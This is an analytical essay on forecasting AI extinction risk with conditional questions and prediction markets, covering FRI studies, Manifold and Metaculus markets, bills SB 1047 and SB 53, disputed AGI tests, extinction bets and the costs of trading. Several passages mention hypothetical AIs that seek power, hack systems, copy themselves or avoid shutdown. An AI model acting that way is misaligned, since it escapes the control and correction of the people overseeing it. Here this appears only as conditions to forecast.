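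The usefulness of a conditional question depends partly on how likely the event is. In a simplified example, a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10%. Event A has a 50% chance of happening and would move the estimate to 15% if it happened and 5% if it didn't, so the expected change is 5 percentage points. Event B would move the estimate to 60%, but it has only a 1% chance of happening. If B didn't happen, the estimate would drop by about half a point, so the expected change across both outcomes is 1 point. Asking about A is therefore more useful, even though B would change the estimate more if it happened.

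The study reports the value as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of learning the answer to the extinction question. In the example, learning that answer has a 10% chance of moving the forecaster up by 90 points and a 90% chance of moving them down by 10, so the expected size of the change is 18 points. Event A is worth 28% of the maximum and event B about 6%.

The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The table lists the five questions from each set that the superforecasters rated highest.

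| From the interviews | Share of maximum | From the platforms | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success in aligning superhuman AI | 0.28% |
| "Administrative disempowerment" by 2030 | 3.55% | A well-known bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Fast growth in deep learning revenue | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers must disable a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 1.59% | Human–machine intelligence parity | 0.14% |
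| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

One of the winners, administrative disempowerment, means that AI systems seriously restrict people's lives in some country, for example by freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year or by preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Another, the power-seeking question, requires that developers spend more than $5 million trying to disable or destroy an AI after it has, for instance, hacked systems or gained control of significant resources.

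Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those that settle between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the platforms, whose users choose questions out of interest rather than for how well they predict extinction. It still suggests that people who want early warning of a catastrophe should not rely only on the most popular AI questions.

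Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also gave weight to advanced capabilities and to whether alignment had succeeded. One such question asked whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. Because of this difference, it may be hard to find a law that would worry or reassure both groups equally. Superforecasters expected to learn almost nothing about extinction from the platform question about restricting computing power.

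These values are the forecasters' predictions about their own future opinions. There were only eight forecasters, and they worked quickly on conditional questions with small probabilities. FRI suggests checking from 2030 whether they change their minds as they expected. Even the best question, at 6.34% of the maximum, would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, experts put extinction at more than twice as likely if a warning shot happened as if it didn't. This surprised one reader, since a warning shot might also frighten governments into acting. The reader accepted that such an event would be evidence of a more dangerous world, but asked why the experts were so confident that this outweighed any benefit from the alarm. A conditional forecast combines the evidence an event provides and the effects it has in one number, as it does for policies.

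### What Metaculus and Manifold users did with the trees

FRI put its best questions on both sites in August 2024. The Metaculus series, *Conditional Trees: AI Risk* (2024), has the extinction question, four indicators and four conditional pairs that link them. In October 2025, the extinction question stood at 2% with 76 forecasters. The experts in the original study averaged 17%.

On Manifold the same indicators appear as conditions in a single market on extinction caused by AI. These were the prices in May 2026:

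| Indicator | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, an AI catastrophe gets an insufficient response | 66% | 4% (catastrophe, but sufficient response) |
| By 2050, people shut down an AI for seeking power | 45% | 13% |
| By 2030, AI causes administrative disempowerment | 34% | 8% |
| From 2023 to 2030, deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 13% | 5% |

The order looks sensible, but the prices are barely consistent with each other. In each of the last three rows, the overall risk must lie between the two conditional risks. The shutdown row therefore puts it at 13% or more, and the revenue row puts it at 13% or less. Apart from rounding, both can be right only if the overall risk is exactly 13%, revenue is certain to double on schedule, and nobody will ever shut down an AI for seeking power. Only two people had traded in the market, so hardly anyone was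 there to notice the mismatch and profit from it.

Experts' answers can be inconsistent too. The essay on aggregated forecasts describes a 2023 survey that asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and how likely this was to happen because humans couldn't control AI. The experts gave the second event a higher probability, although it can't be more likely than the first because it is one way the first could happen.

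### What would bring sceptics and worriers together

In a separate project in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were all subject experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds.

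The median sceptic began with a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended with 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Many said their change had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain why the two groups stayed so far apart, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well.

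The groups hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Dividing each group's catastrophe figure by its figure for powerful AI gives a rough risk of catastrophe, given powerful AI, of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about this conditional probability, which a market on catastrophe given AGI would estimate.

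Near-term questions explained little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do dangerous things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations more than theoretical arguments, while its absence would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without those abilities appearing. Either answer should narrow the gap, but the expected reduction for the median pair of participants was only about 1.2 points out of 22.7, or 5%.

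FRI had hoped for more, but points out that a single question is unlikely to settle the matter for people who disagree this much. If one could, they would probably disagree less already. The near-term economic effects of AI, often discussed as a sign of what is to come, were not a strong crux for either group.

The gap was much smaller over a longer period and a wider set of harms. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects within a thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Much of this disagreement is about speed, but a contract that ends in 2035, or even 2100, would make it look partly like a disagreement about danger.

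### Markets on California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Under the bill's main test, a model was covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The blogger Zvi wrote that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

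Before the bill was vetoed, Manifold users asked what would happen if it passed. One market, close to the contract that policymakers would most like to have, was on whether AI would do $500 million worth of damage before 2027 if the bill became law. The veto meant that the market's condition could never be met, so only a market on the same damage without the law could still have produced an answer.

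Three others asked about the law's reach.

| Question, supposing SB 1047 became law | Price | Traders | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the 10²⁶ threshold rise before 2030? | 53% | 36 | Still open in December 2025 |
| Will the law cover an open-source model before 2029, leaving out six large developers? | 45% | 6 | Still open in January 2025 |
| Will it cover models from more than ten organisations in 2029? | None (void) | 13 | N/A on 22 October |

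The first, Manifold's market on the computing threshold, has the most detailed rules. It would resolve yes if the legal threshold was higher on 1 June 2030, although the title reads "before 2030". It would resolve no if the threshold stayed the same or fell, or if a federal law with much the same effect replaced the bill. If the bill failed, or if AI wiped out humanity before 2030, the market would be void.

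Its author expected the cost of training a model of that size to fall from $100 million to about $6 million by 2030, which would bring smaller developers under the law and create pressure to raise the threshold. The legislature then amended the bill to also require a training cost of $100 million. A trader asked how this affected the market and was told that raising either threshold would now count. This slightly changed the question for anyone who had already traded.

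Another user asked whether it would be better to offer joint outcomes, such as "passed and raised" and "passed and not raised". The reply was that traders would then also have to judge the chance of the bill passing. A called-off contract removes that need, but one trader who bet on no still cited the bill's poor prospects, along with a better reason, the short time left to change the threshold.

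After the veto, the 53% was meaningless as a forecast because the rules required every trade to be undone. Somebody asked Manifold's moderators to close the market as ambiguous, but it was still open more than a year after the veto. *If passed, will SB 1047 cover any Open Source model before 2029* was also still open months after it should have resolved N/A under its rules. A reader who finds such a price in a search could easily mistake it for a live estimate.

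The remaining Manifold market, on the number of organisations covered, closed as its rules required. One trader had called the price "crazy low", put the true chance at around 80% and bet 200 mana on yes. The trader gained nothing from the bet, whether or not the estimate was right.

### Later laws and other policies

California later passed an AI safety law, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to meet any particular standard.

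Manifold had a market on whether such a law would pass, *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* At one point it stood at 47% with 12 traders, and it had 17 by the time it resolved yes on 4 October. It did not cover the law's consequences. A conditional contract on SB 53 would have become an ordinary contract once Newsom signed, and traders could then have bet on later damage without any risk of a refund. The outcome could be based on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage according to the Assembly's analysis.

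In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, held a workshop that came closest to forecasting a policy's effect. Around 20 forecasters and subject experts spent two days considering four possible worlds in 2030. They picked out developments that might lead to each world and US government policies that could affect those developments, then made forecasts.

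Forecasters estimated how many organisations or governments would be at the forefront of transformative AI in 2030, with and without certain policies on AI hardware. An actor counted if it had done a training run with at least about a tenth of the computing power behind the first transformative system. The median chance of more than ten such actors was 51% with the hardware policies and 68% without them.

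The direction makes sense, since tighter control of chips should leave fewer developers able to compete. But only five or six people answered each question on average. With five answers, the median is the third-highest, so one participant changing their mind could account for much of the 17-point gap. The organisers described the forecasts as having low to moderate resilience, and acknowledged that the number of leading developers was only one of the effects worth studying. Having fewer developers might reduce racing or concentrate power, and the forecast does not cover how either would affect the chance of a catastrophe.

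Some participants also wrote a story about a lasting pause in AI development. In it, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians around the world, and the scandal leads to an American-backed treaty that bans training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. China at first resists, then complies in return for access to AI chips. The story describes how a pause could come about, but a conditional pair would need the probabilities of catastrophe with and without a pause, which a story cannot provide.

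Kendiukhov's list includes Manifold markets on an international moratorium on AGI development by the end of 2033 and on military action by 2030 or 2035 to slow AI down. Each market estimates the probability of an event that could serve as a condition in a conditional market. To learn whether traders think a moratorium would make people safer, someone would have to set up markets on an outcome with and without a moratorium, and find traders for both.

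## Conditions that fail, come late or cannot be settled

A contract on catastrophe given AGI can show who was right only if AGI arrives by the deadline, someone rules that it has arrived, and the winners survive to collect. Traders who expect any of these conditions to fail will often move the price away from the true probability.

### Void markets leave no track record

When a condition fails, as it did for the SB 1047 markets, nobody can check whether the price was accurate. A site's track record on conditional forecasts therefore covers only the conditions that came true. If a site asks 50 questions with conditions that are 90% likely and 50 with conditions that are 10% likely, about 45 of the likely conditions and 5 of the unlikely ones will come true, so nine-tenths of the scores will come from likely conditions. Those might be bills that had nearly passed, which people know a lot about.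 Good scores on them give little reason to trust a forecast that depends on a worldwide moratorium. The site would need to ask about 500 questions with 10% conditions to get 50 scores on them.

Nearly all questions about AGI would share one condition, so asking 500 of them wouldn't solve this. Metaculus's 33 "Five Years After AGI" questions, for example, all depend on AGI arriving. If it arrives in a way forecasters didn't foresee, many of the answers could be wrong for the same reason, so the series would be closer to one test than to 33.

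People usually ask a conditional pair of questions to learn the gap between the two forecasts. No one can check that gap, because only one of the forecasts can be compared with what happens.

Any track record that people can read will favour lower forecasts of extinction, whatever the real risk was, because nobody will be left to work out the scores if extinction happens. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 2% chance and another gives it 50%. If humanity survives, the logarithmic rule scores them −0.02 and −0.69, so the first forecaster does better.

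### Manifold's limits on N/A

An exchange can hold back a seller's profit until the condition is settled. Manifold instead pays the profit immediately and takes it back if the market resolves N/A. A user who has lost the money by then can end up with a negative balance.

In May 2024 Manifold was preparing to let users win real money through a sweepstakes system. Alexander reported in *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) that the company would therefore have to tighten its rules and would ban N/A resolutions. The company said it wanted to stop traders from abusing the system by cashing out profits that a later N/A would take back. The ban was awkward for people who had already promised their traders an N/A if a condition failed.

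For conditional questions, Manifold suggested a market with four answers, one for each combination of condition and outcome, which is the four-share design again.

Users also proposed "N/A shares", which pay out if a market is void. In an example from a Manifold market on whether the site would adopt them, the automated dealer starts with 1,000 shares each of yes, no and N/A. An ordinary user who spends 100 mana on yes gets about 190 yes shares and 100 N/A shares, so a void returns the original 100 mana. An experienced user can give up that protection and get about 274 yes shares for the same 100 mana. Nobody has to reverse earlier trades, and the price of N/A shares shows how likely traders think a void is. But anyone holding a lot of N/A shares has a reason to argue for a void. In September 2025 traders gave the idea a 5% chance of adoption by the end of the year.

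Under its April 2026 rules, Manifold still reversed trades when a market resolved N/A, so sellers lost their profits and could end up with negative balances. According to its help page, only moderators and staff can resolve a market N/A, and users shouldn't create markets that rely on N/A resolutions. Under Manifold's guidance, moderators should first contact the creator if a market's rules have become unclear. If that fails, three moderators may settle the market if they all agree on one reading. Otherwise, they should resolve it N/A.

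Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* explains how a void can be unfair even when everyone gets their money back. Someone could open a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bet heavily on yes. If no aliens came, they could call the question ambiguous and void the market, so they could win but never lose. The essay suggests that a void is fair only if it was equally likely under every possible outcome. A called-off contract on AGI meets that standard if it can be voided only because AGI didn't arrive, but not if a catastrophe would also make a void more likely, for instance by putting the exchange out of business.

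### Has AGI already arrived?

Some conditions stay open because people cannot agree on whether they have come true. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a Metaculus question, can stay open until 2200. In October 2025, about 1,700 forecasters expected such a system in October 2027. Another question, on how long superintelligence would take to follow, uses this one as its condition. The forecast at the time was 32.8 months.

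The test for "weakly general" has four parts. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarises a February post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, which counted three parts as met and only the fourth, a classic Atari game, as remaining. Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing a Turing test equivalent to one from the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots that imitate people. He also counted GPT-3's pass on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in reading, and GPT-4's score on the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

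A market's judge could accept the Turing test result in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Participants talked for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to act like a human, they chose it 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person.

Another judge could reject it because five minutes is short and the result depended on the instructions. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, the rate at which GPT-4.5 was judged human fell to 36% without them. The Loebner Prize doesn't help much either, since Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as ambiguous. The three passes also came from three different models, so they don't show that any one system could do everything on the list.

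The Atari game is probably no longer much of an obstacle. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out the goals of unfamiliar environments. The model scored 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between steps. A strict judge would still require one system to pass all four parts as written, but a lenient one might decide that today's models clearly meet the intent of the question.

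A stricter Metaculus question requires an AI to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges and assemble a model Ferrari, among other things. Metaculus staff decide whether a Turing test was well enough designed, according to the copy of the rules in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system*. In October 2025 the stricter question's forecast was June 2033, more than five years later than the weaker question's. A contract on "AGI by 2030" would probably count under the weaker definition and be void under the stricter one. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders put the chance that even the stricter question is too weak at 76%.

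Public statements don't settle whether AGI has arrived. After Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." The AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Bauschard (2026) noted the next day, in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, that OpenAI had not officially declared that it had built AGI. Even a contract that depended on a company's announcement would therefore be open to dispute. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser found that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and still hasn't arrived by others.

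### How a disputed test changes the price

The earlier prices implied a 40% chance of AGI by 2030 and a risk of catastrophe of 10% with it, 5% without it and 7% overall. Suppose traders set those prices expecting a strict judge. If they instead expected a lenient judge who would rule that current models already count as AGI, the condition would be certain to come true, and the risk "given AGI" would equal the overall risk of 7%.

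If traders think the two judges are equally likely, the condition's price is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40%, or 70%. The joint contract is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4, or 5.5 cents. Dividing the joint price by the condition's price gives a conditional risk of 7.9%, which is wrong under either definition. It is closer to the lenient judge's 7% than to the strict judge's 10% because the lenient judge always rules that the condition is met, while the strict judge does so only 40% of the time.

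Now suppose a similar market elsewhere resolves yes, and traders raise their estimated chance of a lenient ruling to 80%. The condition's price rises to 88% and the conditional risk falls to 7.3%. Someone following the prices might conclude that AGI had become more likely and safer, when traders had only changed their minds about how the judge would rule.

### What the rules need to cover

A precise test can still give an unintended answer. Alexander describes a Metaculus question on when there would be a war between great powers, defined as countries in the top ten for military spending. Russia's invasion pushed Ukraine's military spending up to eighth place, and the question resolved yes. A commenter under *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues that, in general, more detailed rules are more likely to produce an answer that doesn't match the question people wanted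 to ask.

When a market's rules are loose, an answer can cover much more than its label suggests. In Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, traders gave "benign superintelligence" 27%. The creator later said this answer would apply even if the superintelligence was malign and had killed many people, as long as humanity survived. "AI winter", at 33%, would cover any future with neither superintelligence nor serious political limits on AI, even if progress hadn't stopped.

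The rules should also specify whether a system must have passed the test by the deadline or only be capable of passing it. Manifold's *AGI When?*, with about 1,100 traders, resolves to the year in which there is an AI that could pass a demanding Turing test. Its rules were still labelled a draft in May 2026. One trader asked when the tests would take place, and another replied that none seemed to be planned. The market's expected date moved from 2038 in March to 2046 in May, although AI was improving quickly. Doubts about whether anyone will ever run the test may explain part of the change.

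A market also needs someone available to judge the outcome. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, leaving traders to discuss which other market's rules they should adopt. Polymarket has a formal process for clarifying its markets. According to its *How Are Markets Clarified?*, the written rules override the title, and the company may add "Additional context" during trading if something unforeseen happens. A price from before such a note may therefore apply to a slightly different question.

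Contracts on laws need rules for amendments and replacements. The veto of SB 1047 would not have settled a contract on "any California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans", and SB 53 later met that description. But such broad wording makes the contract's price harder to interpret, because the eventual law could be much weaker than the one traders had in mind. The rules should also cover laws that are blocked by a court or overridden by federal law before they have had any effect.

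The price also depends on how much time is left in the contract when the condition is met. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% in each year after AGI arrives, and the contract ends in December 2035. The total risk is 16.6% if AGI arrives at the start of 2027, leaving nine years, but 9.6% if it arrives at the end of 2030, leaving five. The price would therefore fall as the expected date of AGI moved later, even if AGI was no safer. Counting a fixed number of years from AGI's arrival avoids this, provided the closing date can move. Either way, the rules need to cover a catastrophe that happens before anyone has ruled on whether the AI involved was AGI.

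### When the winners cannot collect

Money may be worth much less, or nothing, after a catastrophe. Let p be the probability of catastrophe given AGI, c the price of the called-off contract, and v the value of a dollar after a catastrophe as a fraction of its ordinary value.

If the catastrophe happens, the buyer gains 1 − c dollars, but they are worth only v × (1 − c). If it doesn't, the buyer loses c dollars at their full value. The buyer breaks even when

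p × v × (1 − c) = (1 − p) × c, which gives c = pv / (pv + 1 − p).

If the probability of catastrophe (p) is 20% and money is worth a tenth as much afterwards (v = 0.1), the price is 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. Sellers have no reason to demand more, because the money they would owe after a catastrophe is worth just as little to them.

| Value of a dollar after the catastrophe | Price when the true risk is 20% |
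|---|---|
| $1 | 20% |
| 50 cents | 11.1% |
| 10 cents | 2.4% |
| 1 cent | 0.2% |
| Nothing | 0% |

Readers can correct the price only if they know v, and traders may disagree about v as much as they do about p. The problem is small for a disaster that kills a million people, since most traders would survive and still need money. For extinction, v is zero, so the price carries no information about the risk.

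Cancelling contracts more often after a catastrophe has the same effect. If the exchange cancelled the contract in half of all catastrophes, buyers would collect in only half of the cases in which they were right. The price would be 11.1%, the same as if money had lost half its value.

AGI that goes well could also change what money is worth. If nearly everyone becomes rich, an extra dollar will matter less. But if people can no longer earn much by working, savings could matter more. The conditional price depends on the value of a dollar after a catastrophe relative to its value after AGI without one. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe given AGI is 20%. If a dollar is worth 10 cents after a catastrophe and 50 cents after AGI without one, the ratio is 0.2 and the price is 4.8%. If abundance halves the value of money in both cases, the conditional price stays at the correct 20%, but the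 contract on AGI itself would be priced too low. With a 40% chance of AGI, it would trade at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25 cents.

Manifold discourages markets that nobody could settle, and its *Guidance for running a market* gives "Will all humans die by AI" as an example. Such markets don't count towards the site's leagues. They may also lose the mana that Manifold normally adds as traders join, though Manifold may keep adding it if a market seems valuable.

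### Bets that pay the pessimist first

Two people can bet on extinction if the optimist pays at the start. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky must repay Caplan if "biological humans" are still on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) describes a second bet with the same deadline. Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended.

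Colbourn had already made a larger bet. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) sets out the terms. Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any heir is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million per year.

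Grilo assumes that investments return 5% a year after inflation. At that rate, a payment of €20,000 in January 2028 was worth about €16,700 when the bet began. Someone who gives extinction a probability p expects to make that payment with probability 1 − p, so taking €10,000 is worthwhile if p is above 40%, the break-even point. Caplan's 2026 bet, which doubles the money in under four years, has a similar break-even point. The 2017 bet took 12 years to double the money, so its break-even point was only about 10%.

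These percentages are poor estimates of anyone's beliefs, because a pessimist could instead take out an ordinary loan, which would also go unpaid if everyone died. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the bet with Grilo, argued that Colbourn could have borrowed the €10,000 and repaid about €15,000. Grilo's terms are equivalent to a loan at 21% a year above inflation, so a pessimist who can borrow at a lower rate has no financial reason to accept them, however likely doom seems. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend without a stable income and that loans against cryptocurrency cost around 10%. Colbourn also wanted to show how seriously they took the risk, and thought that money for PauseAI would do more good in 2024 than in 2028.

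The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to pay. A commenter pointed out that someone who is sure the world will end has good reason to spend all the money first. Grilo calculated that the bet was worth making if at least 60% of the repayment arrived. Collateral would make default less likely, but the pessimist takes the bet to have more to spend before the end, and locking away €20,000 to receive €10,000 would leave less. Colbourn had heard that a court wouldn't enforce a bet secured on a house.

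None of these bets is conditional on AGI. In a conditional version, the pessimist could repay double if AGI arrived and people survived, but only the original sum plus ordinary interest if AGI hadn't arrived by the deadline. The two sides would then have to agree on who decides whether AGI has arrived.

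## Why few people trade these contracts, and what that does to the price

Trading a contract on catastrophe given AGI may be a poor use of money even if the rules are clear and everyone expects to be able to collect. A trader gains only if the condition is met, but pays fees and waits for the money in every case.

### What fees and waiting cost

As shown earlier, someone who buys a called-off contract at price c makes q × (r − c) on average before costs, where q is the chance that the condition is met and r is the buyer's probability of the outcome if it is. If the exchange charges a fee f per contract and keeps it after a void, the buyer makes money on average only if r − c is larger than f/q.

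Under an old fee schedule that Kalshi filed with its regulator, the fee for a contract at price P is 0.07 × P × (1 − P), or about 0.63 cents at a price of 10 cents. If traders paid that fee even when a contract was called off, and the condition had a 40% chance of being met, correcting a 10-cent price would be profitable only if the price was wrong by more than 1.6 percentage points. If the condition had a 5% chance, the price would have to be wrong by more than 12.6 points.

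Waiting usually costs more. Suppose all payments and refunds come after ten years and money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, so that a dollar would grow to $1.48. The buyer pays c now and gets back q × r + (1 − q) × c on average. Buying beats investing the money elsewhere if

q × r + (1 − q) × c > 1.48 × c, which gives r > c × (1 + 0.48/q).

If q is 40%, the bracket comes to 2.2. A buyer at 10 cents must therefore believe that the risk is above 22%.

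Similarly, someone who buys "no" for 1 − c needs 1 − r to be more than 2.2 × (1 − c). A trader who believes the risk is 5% should buy "yes" only below 2.3 cents (0.05/2.2) and "no" only below 43.2 cents (0.95/2.2). "No" costs less than 43.2 cents only when "yes" costs more than 56.8 cents, so this trader has no profitable trade when "yes" is priced between about 2 and 57 cents.

The table gives the range of prices at which someone who believes 5% would stay out.

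| Chance of the condition | One-year wait | Ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 4.8% to 8.7% | 3.4% to 35.8% |
| 40% | 4.5% to 13.6% | 2.3% to 56.8% |
| 5% | 2.8% to 47.2% | 0.5% to 91.0% |

Even an ordinary contract has a wide range if it takes ten years to pay. An unlikely condition makes the range much wider, because the trader ties up the whole stake for a small chance of any profit. Early refunds narrow the range a little. If the deadline for AGI were four years away and voided contracts were refunded then, the range for a 40% condition would shrink to about 3% to 47%.

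Tom and Mira would have traded at any price between 5 and 50 cents, but now they can't agree on one. Tom, who gives AGI only an 8% chance, will pay no more than 7 cents, and Mira won't sell below 41. The price could stay anywhere between 7 and 41 cents for years without either of them trading.

Waiting also means that people who think AGI is unlikely need a much better price before they trade, so they tend to stay out of the market. The price then leans towards the views of people who expect AGI soon.

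A joint contract has the same problem. Suppose it trades at 4 cents and a trader thinks it is worth 2. To correct the price, the trader has to buy "no" for 96 cents. Invested elsewhere, that money would grow to $1.42 in ten years, but the contract can pay at most $1. The trade isn't worth making until the joint contract costs more than 34 cents. Until then, dividing its price by the price of the AGI contract magnifies the error.

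### Which exchanges pay interest

If an exchange pays interest on the money in a position, the trader gives up only the difference between that rate and the rate available elsewhere. If the exchange pays 4%, the range in the example disappears. If it pays 3.25%, a dollar on the exchange grows to $1.38, so the 0.48 in the formula falls to 0.10 and the range for a 40% condition narrows to about 4% to 25%. Tom would then pay up to 22 cents and Mira would sell at anything above 16 cents, so they could trade.

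Kalshi pays interest on cash and on open positions, including the collateral behind them. Its rate was 3.50% in March 2026, and Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem* later put it at 3.25%. The brokerage Interactive Brokers pays 3.13% on the market value of its forecast contracts. Polymarket pays 4% from its own treasury, but only on markets it selects. The examples in blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* are about elections and the fates of national leaders, not AI.

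These rates may not satisfy people who expect AGI soon, since many of them will also expect AI company shares to do well. For someone who could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the range is still about 1% to 76% even with 3.25% interest.

One remedy would be to let traders stake shares in an index fund instead of dollars, so that the stake keeps growing while they wait. Another would be to chain short markets together, so that each year's market pays according to the next year's price and only the last depends on what happened. This lets traders leave after a year, but it doesn't give them much reason to correct a bad price. If the price is 30% and should be 5%, a seller profits after one year only if others have started to correct it by then. Otherwise, the seller must keep renewing the trade until the last market, which takes as long as before.

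### How three mana got Whitmer into a newsletter

In the summer of 2024, Manifold had a popular market on whether Kamala Harris would win the presidency given each possible running mate. The columnist Matt Yglesias cited it to argue that Harris should spend more time courting Republicans who opposed Donald Trump. Bets on a possible running mate would be void if Harris chose someone else, and Manifold would keep its share of the fees.

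Someone pushed the price for Michigan governor Gretchen Whitmer down to 38%. Another trader spent 140 mana (14 to 20 cents) to bring it back to 44%, the price of a Harris victory overall, and expected to lose only about 3 mana when the bet became void. That bet was still holding the price up when Manifold's politics newsletter gave Whitmer four paragraphs and cited the price as evidence that she was a viable choice.

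The trader had no special knowledge about Whitmer and returned the price to Harris's overall odds because they saw no good reason for it to be different. The newsletter treated the move as a point in Whitmer's favour.

Rough arithmetic shows why nobody else had corrected the price. The 140 mana bought about 340 shares at an average of 41%. If 44% was the right price, the shares were worth about 10 mana more than they cost, but only if Harris chose Whitmer. Fees took 3 mana either way, so the trade made sense as an investment only if Whitmer's chance of selection was above about 30%.

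The newsletter's author agreed that citing the price had been sloppy, but said they had already believed a Harris–Whitmer ticket had about those odds. They still thought conditional markets could be useful when the condition had more than a 25% chance and confounding wasn't too severe. Another defender gave the example of a market on border crossings conditional on which party wins the presidency. Each condition has about a 50% chance, which halves the incentive to trade but doesn't remove it.

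The formula supports them when the wait is short. With a one-year wait, someone who believes the probability is 5% would not trade at prices between 4.6% and 12% if the condition has a 50% chance of being met, or between 4.3% and 18% if it has a 25% chance. Such a market could reveal a large error but not a difference of a few points. A contract conditional on AGI by 2030 would pass the 25% test if AGI really had a 40% chance of arriving by then, but it may not pay out for many years.

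Some people blamed play money. Manifold traders had also forgotten about a market on whether Trump would be president on 1 January 2026. Its price was 10 percentage points above current markets on whether he would win the election. People with cash at stake would probably have noticed sooner. But real money also gives skilled traders a stronger reason to avoid a contract that is likely to be voided, because they would lose cash in fees. If a trader can win only $100 by correcting a market, someone able to do the research can probably earn more elsewhere.

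Betfair, a large British betting exchange, had plenty of real money on the 2016 American election. One person who calculated each candidate's chance of winning the presidency if nominated recalled that, for candidates with less than about a 10% chance of nomination, the results were noise, ranging from 0% to 100%. This is only one person's memory, but it is some evidence that real money alone would not make such estimates reliable for AGI, because the Betfair markets were far busier than any on AGI.

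### Paying people to trade

A sponsor who wants an answer can pay for trading by funding an automated market maker. Under Hanson's logarithmic rule, the sponsor knows the largest possible loss in advance. With n outcomes and no shares sold, every outcome has the same price and the cost function C equals b ln n. Traders' payments always add up to the rise in C since then. If outcome i happens, the program owes qᵢ, the number of shares people hold in it, so its loss is

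qᵢ − (C − b ln n).

C is always at least qᵢ, so the loss is at most b ln n, which is $693 for two outcomes when b is $1,000.

Suppose a sponsor funds a called-off market with two outcomes, which opens at 50%, and a trader works out that the risk given AGI is 10%. To move the price there, the trader buys 2,197 "no" shares for $1,609. If AGI arrives, the trade makes an average profit of $368. Otherwise it is void, so the expected profit is $147 if AGI has a 40% chance of arriving. If AGI has a 5% chance, the expected profit is $18, which won't pay for much research.

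If the condition has a 5% chance of being met, the sponsor would have to make b twenty times as large to bring the trader's expected profit back to $368, and be ready to lose $13,863. The sponsor's average cost would be no higher than in an ordinary market with b at $1,000, because the sponsor would get all the money back 19 times out of 20. But the trader would have to put up about $32,000.

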